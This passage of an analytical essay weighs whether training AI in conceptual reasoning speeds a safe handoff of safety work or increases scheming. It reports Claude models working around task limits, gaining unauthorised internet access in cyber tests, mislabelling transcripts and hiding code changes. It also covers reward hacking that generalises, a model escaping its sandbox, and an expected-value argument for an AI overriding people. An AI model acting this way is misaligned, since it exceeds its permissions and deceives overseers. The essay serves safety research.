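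A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), adds that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the limit instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer tasks might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

Claude didn't lack skill in these cases. A more skilled model with the same habit would probably find more ways around a restriction. The habit could also do harm in conceptual research, where the right response is sometimes to say that no good argument exists. A persistent AI might produce a bad argument instead. Clearer instructions would help less there, because working out what the question is can be a large part of the research.

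Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. There is no comparable sign to search for when an AI deliberately leaves a gap in a safety argument.

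Some of the known misbehaviour is closer to research. Anthropic has published case studies in which a model pursued its own motives against a user's instructions, for example by mislabelling a transcript, hiding a code change or trying to shape an evaluation. Safety researchers routinely label transcripts and design evaluations, and AIs would do much of this work after a handoff. The case studies show that such sabotage is possible, but not how common it is.

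Poor training can also affect a model's behavior beyond the task where it learned to cheat. Faisal reports an August finding by Anthropic that models which learned to cheat in training later became misaligned in more serious ways. A company that trained a model against an easily fooled judge of philosophical arguments might therefore teach it to bluff about philosophy and also make it less trustworthy in general. This risk makes the test maker's work on better graders more valuable.

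### Whether better reasoning leads to scheming

Skill and trust aren't separate problems if conceptual training makes AI more likely to scheme. A LessWrong writer who diagrammed the argument for handing off to a weaker AI accepts that some of the gain in conceptual skill might carry over to scheming, because an AI that reasons better can also think better about its own values and about how to undermine tests. But the writer expects only partial transfer, because successful scheming also depends on other abilities, such as reasoning without leaving a readable record.

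Suppose a handoff requires a conceptual score of 60, and a model's conceptual ability and its ability to scheme both normally equal its general capability. The company then needs a model with a general capability of 60, which can also scheme at 60. Training that adds 20 points of conceptual ability lets the company stop at a general capability of 40. If a quarter of that gain carries over to scheming, the ability to scheme is 45, which is much safer. If all of it carries over, the ability to scheme is 60 again and the company has gained nothing. If the company continues to a general capability of 60 anyway, the ability to scheme is 65 even when only a quarter carries over. The writer acknowledges this weakness. The training looks considerably worse for a company that hands off on a fixed date or never does.

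One commenter objected that the writer had overlooked two kinds of AI that would look fine in tests. One has goals that agree with human values until it pursues them hard enough. The other already has goals that conflict with people's but isn't coherent, reflective or far-sighted enough to notice. The commenter expects these AIs to become more inclined to scheme almost in proportion to how good they get at conceptual reasoning, and would therefore keep that reasoning as weak as possible at any given level of capability. williawa makes a similar argument.

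For example, an AI might learn both to be honest and to get high scores, but apply the two rules in different situations and never compare them. If its developers then train it to notice contradictions, it might conclude that it really wants high scores and that honesty gets in the way. Carlsmith mentions a similar possibility, in which an AI committed to honesty decides on reflection that this value is misguided or outweighed, and starts deceiving people. Tests such as ACCoRD reward consistent beliefs rather than consistent goals, but an AI that learns to look for contradictions in its beliefs may also look for them in its goals.

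Reflection could also have the opposite result. The same AI might notice that flattering users conflicts with its honesty, and stop flattering them. The result probably depends on what the AI cares about most before it starts to reflect. That is a reason to get an AI's values right before making it much better at philosophy, although nobody can yet check those values reliably.

The commenter's objection also seems weaker if AI will become coherent anyway, because poor reasoning then only postpones the danger until models are more capable. Another commenter suggested that it may be better to improve conceptual reasoning now, while models still write out their reasoning and aren't good enough at scheming to succeed. People would then be more likely to see an AI turn against them while they could still respond. The commenter found this logic compelling but was unsure about it because they had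 many reservations.

Published scores don't settle the question. Claude Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August, cheated more often in Gray Swan's tests than several newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's open-ended tasks but cheated somewhat more. Companies also train models not to cheat, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of conceptual skill. Nor is an agent that takes a shortcut necessarily scheming.

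### Can an AI be aligned and good at philosophy?

Wei Dai suspects a deeper conflict between an AI's competence at philosophy and its alignment with people. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he argues that a good alignment researcher has to understand what values are. Philosophers haven't settled this, so a competent researcher, human or AI, should be uncertain about it. But an AI that is uncertain about what values are can't be sure that it is right to do what people want. If some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks, the AI may have to follow them even when people don't. Or its real values may be the ones it would reach after long reflection, and these may differ from any human's.

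Dai thinks a wise person who is this uncertain should gather generally useful resources to use once moral philosophy is solved, and try to avoid moral catastrophes until then. A wise AI might do the same on its own behalf instead of serving people.

Even a small doubt could be enough to make an AI override people. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that morality requires overriding them, which would be worth 100 units of moral value, and a 90 percent chance that doing so would be a mistake costing 10 units. Overriding them has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so an AI that maximises expected moral value would do it even though it thinks this is probably wrong. An AI that treats human correction as a fixed limit on its actions would not, whatever its doubts. Dai's conflict therefore depends on whether an AI's philosophical beliefs can change its behaviour. He assumes they can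 in current designs.

He also worries about how training would resolve the conflict. An AI that loses reward whenever it doubts its instructions might learn to reject the idea of moral truth, or to be uncertain about morality in general but never about its own values. Either habit would make it worse at alignment research. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them, which would make it less trustworthy. Aiming only for an AI that accepts correction, as Redwood's researchers do, doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the AI would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters.

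One commenter suggested dividing the work among a system that does philosophy without thinking of itself as an agent, another that uses the results to plan on behalf of people, and others that just follow instructions. The commenter didn't know whether the conflict would reappear. It might, since somebody still has to decide which of the philosophy system's conclusions to act on, and after a full handoff that would be an AI. Dai is unsure how much weight to give his argument, which seems strongest against the hope for an AI that is both completely aligned and an excellent philosopher. Moral uncertainty doesn't by itself make someone unreliable, since human judges apply laws they have doubts about.

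Researchers could test part of the argument by comparing a model's ratings of arguments before and after alignment training. If Dai is right, the training should damage the model's judgment of arguments about AI's own values more than its judgment of other arguments. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad propose evolutionary debunking arguments as another hard case. In a typical one, evolution gave people moral beliefs that helped them survive, whether or not the beliefs were true, so people have less reason to trust them. Dale and Saad think a system that becomes unaligned in response to these arguments is probably susceptible to other failures.

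### Testing honest effort

To find out whether skill or trust is the obstacle, testers need conceptual tasks whose answers only they know. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) shows how to do something similar for computer tasks, by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. Testers could plant a shortcut in a philosophical task too, for example by giving an AI a long safety argument with a hidden flaw, plus a note from an earlier reviewer who approved it. An AI that copies the approval either can't find the flaw or hasn't looked for it.

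To tell these apart, testers could say in half of the tasks that experts will check the answer, and in the other half that nobody will. Some possible results are:

| Finds the flaw when it expects a check | Finds the flaw when it expects no check | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Neither, on tasks of this difficulty |
| 90% | 60% | Trust |
| 50% | 50% | Skill, unless the AI is hiding its ability |

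A large difference would be easy to see, but testers would need nearly 700 tasks of each type to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent. The test also works only if the AI believes that nobody will check, so the critic's suggestion of working on models' ability to recognise tests would help whichever side is right.

The test would reveal carelessness and bluffing more reliably than scheming. An AI that gave no dishonest answers in 300 tasks could still have a failure rate of about 1 percent, and a scheming AI might behave well until the stakes were high enough.

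A separate experiment could show whether conceptual training makes models less trustworthy. Researchers could take the two copies from the earlier transfer experiment, one trained on real ratings and the other on shuffled ones, and measure how often each cheats. They would need at least 550 runs per copy to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 8 percent. Carlsmith also suggests letting AIs reflect on their ethical views in a safely contained setting. Researchers could do this with both copies and then measure cheating again. If cheating rose only in the copy with better conceptual skill, and only after it had reflected, that would be strong evidence for the commenter's fear. If it rose in neither, that would be some evidence that the training is safe for models of that strength, though perhaps not for much more capable ones.

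## How the benefit and the risk trade off in a decision

Whether conceptual training is worth doing depends on how much sooner it lets people hand safety work to AI and how much sooner it makes AI dangerous. The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured either quantity.

Suppose the training makes AI that is fit for a handoff arrive *s* months sooner and dangerous AI arrive *d* months sooner. The gap between the two then grows by *s* − *d* months. Projects that run at human speed, such as a campaign for a law, lose *d* months regardless of *s*.

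With *s* = 6 and *d* = 0.5, the gap grows by five and a half months and the campaign loses about two weeks. But if people don't trust the AI enough to hand over to it, extra skill doesn't bring the handoff forward, so *s* = 0. The gap then shrinks by about two weeks, and the campaign still loses about two weeks.

The training leaves the gap unchanged when *s* equals *d*. When it is unclear whether skill or trust is the obstacle, the result depends on how likely each is. If *p* is the probability that skill is the obstacle, the gap changes by 6*p* − *d* months on average, so the training breaks even when *p* = *d*/6.

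| Danger comes sooner by | Change in gap if skill is the obstacle | Change in gap if trust is the obstacle | Chance that skill is the obstacle needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | +5.5 months | −0.5 months | 8% |
| 2 months | +4 months | −2 months | 33% |
| 4 months | +2 months | −4 months | 67% |

If the training's only downside is that it slightly speeds up AI R&D, even someone fairly sure that trust is the obstacle could favour it. If williawa is right that the training also makes scheming start earlier, *d* could be several months, and supporters would need to be fairly confident that skill is the obstacle.

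The table leaves out the loss to the campaign. If a month of campaigning is worth *w* months of gap, the training is worthwhile only when 6*p* is greater than *d*(1 + *w*). With *d* = 0.5 and *w* = 1, *p*, the chance that skill is the obstacle, has to be above 17 percent. With *w* = 5, it has to be above 50 percent, and with *w* = 11, the training is never worthwhile. So a person who puts nearly all their hope in a pause can agree with supporters about *s* and *d* and still reject the work.

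*s* can also fall between the extremes, because a handoff has to wait until AI is both skilled and trusted. Suppose the training makes AI skilled enough in month 4 instead of month 10. If people can't trust the AI until month 7, the handoff moves from month 10 to month 7, so *s* is 3 rather than 6.

### When the argument for training fails

The LessWrong writer who diagrammed the case for an early handoff lists several conditions under which it fails. The case assumes that when AI gets better at conceptual research, a company will train a smaller model than it otherwise would and spend the time saved on testing the model and letting it work.

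If the company never hands the work over to the AI, people still have to check what the AI produces, which limits how much gets done. If they can check ten safety proposals a week, an AI that writes 100 good proposals instead of 50 just leaves more of them unread. The diagram's author concludes that the training would then mainly raise the risk of losing control of the AI. That seems too pessimistic, because an AI with better judgment could choose which ten proposals people read. But the benefit would still be much smaller than supporters hope.

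The training also looks worse if the company hands over to the AI on a fixed date. Better skill can't bring that date forward, so *s* is zero. The AI would do better work after the handoff, which would help against outside dangers such as a reckless rival. But it might also be somewhat better at scheming.

A company can also get trapped by delaying the handoff. Suppose its AI needs four months to deal with a rival, but the company waits until only three months of its lead remain. It now needs a faster AI, so it spends another month training a larger model, which then has only two months to do the job. Each delay makes a larger and riskier model necessary. Conceptual training could help avoid this trap by shortening the job, but only if the company hands over when the AI is ready.

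The company's leaders or the government could also use the AI to seize power illegitimately. The diagram's author expects conceptual skill to carry over significantly to this, because planning a coup also takes forecasting and strategic reasoning. Close oversight protects against a scheming AI but not against a coup, since the plotters may be in charge of the oversight. This risk is a reason to prefer training AI in moral philosophy over strategy.

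The author is also unsure whether larger models are more likely to scheme. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, so developers could train them on a small number of carefully made tasks and have people grade the results more thoroughly. If this made larger models safer, stopping at a smaller one would be a mistake, and training AI in conceptual research would lose much of its safety benefit.

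Finally, the leading company has to be willing to slow down. In their essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny worry that a company might ignore its AI's advice to slow down, or tell the AI to go almost as fast as possible. They imagine leaders who would rather have a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 percent chance of an AI takeover, than a 20 percent chance of building it with no risk of takeover.

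Even a careful company might gain less from conceptual training than it seems. Greenblatt and Stastny think that by default somewhat more of the risk from a handoff comes from AI that isn't wise, competent or aligned enough than from scheming. But they think scheming is probably most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead time. So poor judgment is a smaller share of the risk for the companies most likely to use conceptual training well. The training could still help them by letting them hand off to a weaker model.

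### Would a leading company slow down?

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, chief executive Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

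On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Companies would measure their models' perplexity and agree not to go beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

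Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it doesn't count what models learn from reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's figures. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have about the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warned that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

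The companies do seem willing to make some sacrifices. The Rupture Brief quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic does this only sometimes and is still racing to superintelligence.

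A short pause is weak evidence that a company would use most of its lead for safety work while a rival caught up, and OpenAI had released a new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. It is also unclear whether any company has much of a lead, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. The gap may be larger between their unreleased models, but outsiders can't count on that.

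An agreement could give every company more time, but each would need to know that the others were keeping to it. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside body to check compliance, and that each company measures loss on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable. Anthropic has gone further on outside checks, saying in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

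Companies might also reach such limits quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the limits were 0.02 apart, a company would take nearly 11 months to get from one to the next at the old pace, but only about seven weeks at the new one. Companies would soon have to choose between stopping and breaking the agreement.

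A limit on loss that held would make conceptual training safer. If AI R&D went slightly faster, a company would reach the limit sooner but would then have to wait, so *d* might be close to zero. But conceptual training usually comes after pretraining, so the limit wouldn't restrict it. If companies responded to the limit with more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears, better ways of grading hard-to-check work would become more valuable, and *d* could rise.

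These proposals also make a full handoff less likely. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and Amodei's principles for AI legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Greenblatt and Stastny's plan would have AI build its own successors without people checking each step, which is very close to what Kaplan and Amodei want to prevent. The more seriously companies take these proposals, the more the benefit of conceptual training has to come from AI that assists people rather than replaces them.

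### Which kinds of work are riskiest

The benefit and the risk also depend on what researchers build. The ratings in this table are rough judgments based on how easily each kind of work could help AI R&D:

| Kind of work | Main benefit | Main way it could do harm | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluation | Warns a developer not to trust a model | A developer uses it to improve models | Low |
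| Public ranking | Lets anyone compare models | Companies compete to raise their scores | Low to moderate |
| Narrow dataset | Improves one subject, such as moral philosophy | Better judgment carries over to AI R&D | Low to moderate |
| Grader prompt | Helps AI reward good arguments | Companies adapt it to grade research proposals | Moderate |
| New general training method | Could improve many skills at once | Companies use it directly for AI R&D | High |

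A private evaluation can be useful even if *s* and *d* are both zero, because it can warn a company that a handoff would be premature. The months in the model don't capture this benefit.

A public ranking can warn people in the same way, but it also encourages companies to raise their scores. The people who run the ranking can choose the questions, but they can't control how companies train their models. A company might collect a few hundred ratings of philosophical arguments, or it might take the much riskier approach of looking for a general way to improve reasoning about questions without checkable answers.

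The risk of a dataset depends a lot on its subject. The test maker who replied to the LessWrong critic would like AI to be good at judging whether there should be a pause, because this would help whichever side is right. He is less sure about a dataset that makes AI better at lobbying for a pause. He would be happy to train on web pages that make substantive arguments for a pause, but considers a more psychological approach risky. This distinction seems right, because skill at persuasion mostly helps whoever has the strongest AI, whatever they want to argue for.

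Grader prompts help make an existing training method work in philosophy. The method is already public, so a prompt gives companies little new knowledge. But a prompt is easy to adapt, since rewriting one takes an afternoon, while collecting new expert ratings takes weeks. With a few changes, an instruction to check whether an objection undermines a philosophical position could become an instruction to check whether a criticism undermines a research proposal.

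Supporters of conceptual training also avoid working on new general training methods, since these would probably carry over between subjects and other researchers would probably find them anyway. Some methods might help philosophy more than mathematics or AI R&D, but the test maker doesn't think even these are very promising to work on, because many people are already exploring them.

Greenblatt and Stastny point out a similar problem with teaching models to learn from fewer examples. Models could then learn more from scarce expert ratings, but other training would also become more efficient, which could leave the company with a more capable AI than it wants at the handoff. They think it might make sense to work on making AI generally more useful well into takeoff, if there were no other good way to remove an obstacle to safety work.

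A modest project can therefore be better than a powerful one. Suppose a general method has *s* = 6 and *d* = 5, while a dataset has *s* = 2 and *d* = 0.1. The method widens the gap by one month but leaves human-speed projects with five fewer months. The dataset widens the gap by nearly two months and leaves them with three fewer days.

### Alternatives have side effects too

The LessWrong critic would rather reduce models' awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, people may trust it when they shouldn't. The critic considers this work clearly good, with few side effects, and at least as useful for a handoff as conceptual training.

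The test maker's general reply is that other alignment projects have side effects too. For example, experiments on alignment training teach both AI companies and the models more about what training does.

Work on test awareness could also backfire in a way unrelated to AI R&D. Suppose a model recognises 40 percent of its tests and says so in half of those cases. If training only stops the model from saying so, testers will see the rate of reported recognition fall from 20 percent to zero, while the model still recognises 40 percent of the tests. People would then trust the model more without good reason. Researchers would have to show that the model no longer recognises the tests, which is harder than showing that it no longer says so.

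One commenter argued that better AI safety researchers would also speed up the critic's preferred projects. The critic replied that improving AI is probably harder and less direct than working on the obstacle itself, especially while ordinary alignment research still has many easy gains to make, but accepted that this argument may weaken as those gains run out. The critic added that in high-stakes work, an AI researcher will have to be trustworthy to count as better.

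The value of each kind of work may also depend on the other. Suppose AI would become both skilled enough and trustworthy enough for the handoff in month 10. Reaching only one of these sooner wouldn't bring the handoff forward, but reaching both three months sooner would bring it forward by three months. So the case for conceptual training is stronger if other people are making good progress on trust, and a funder who can't tell which obstacle will last longer has a reason to support both.

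Another commenter would prioritize computing power and access to models, because automated safety work will need both in most scenarios and they have fewer downsides. If a company moved computing power from capability research to safety research, safety work would go faster and dangerous AI would probably come later, so *d* would be negative. By both camps' standards, this would be better than any conceptual dataset. However, outsiders can build a dataset, but only the company can make this decision.

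### Precautions

Researchers who go ahead can still limit the harm by restricting access to a dataset, as the LMCA team did. They can widen access later if the risk turns out to be small, but they can't withdraw what they have already published, such as LMCA's rubric.

The critic wants researchers to invite outsiders to look for flaws in their plans. This helps with the unilateralist's curse, in which several groups decide separately whether to do something risky, and the most optimistic group may go ahead even if the others are right to hold back. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of ten groups has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If they judge independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. Talking to the other groups first would make this less likely. Outside critics also have less reason than a dataset's makers to hope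 that its side effects are small.

The critic also recommends deciding in advance how to handle dangerous findings. For example, researchers could agree to test any new method on AI R&D tasks before releasing it. They might publish the method if it gives less than a tenth of the benefit of training directly on those tasks, share it only with a few safety groups if it gives somewhat more, and keep it private if it gives more than half. Choosing the thresholds before anyone has an exciting result to publish matters more than their exact values.

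Such a policy has to cover partner companies as well as the public. The Conceptual Reasoning Index team works with Anthropic, so keeping a method off the internet wouldn't stop it from reaching one of the companies most likely to start takeoff. The researchers could agree with Anthropic beforehand on what its staff may use to train models, but they would have to trust the company to keep its word.

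weyxie proposes measuring harmful skills alongside useful ones. For instance, researchers could check whether training a model to give consistent probabilities also makes it better at deception or more inclined to deceive. They could then build a benchmark that rewards only the kinds of reasoning that favour safe superintelligence over unsafe superintelligence. This would address *d* more directly than a test of AI R&D alone, because it could also detect the skills that worry williawa.

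Researchers shouldn't train a model to score low on deception tests, since it might learn to hide its ability to deceive rather than lose it. They could keep those tests private and use them only to compare kinds of training. If consistency training and argument training improved conceptual reasoning equally, but only argument training made models better at deceiving people, a developer would have a good reason to choose consistency training. The developer would also have to repeat the comparison on stronger models, which may make more use of the same training.
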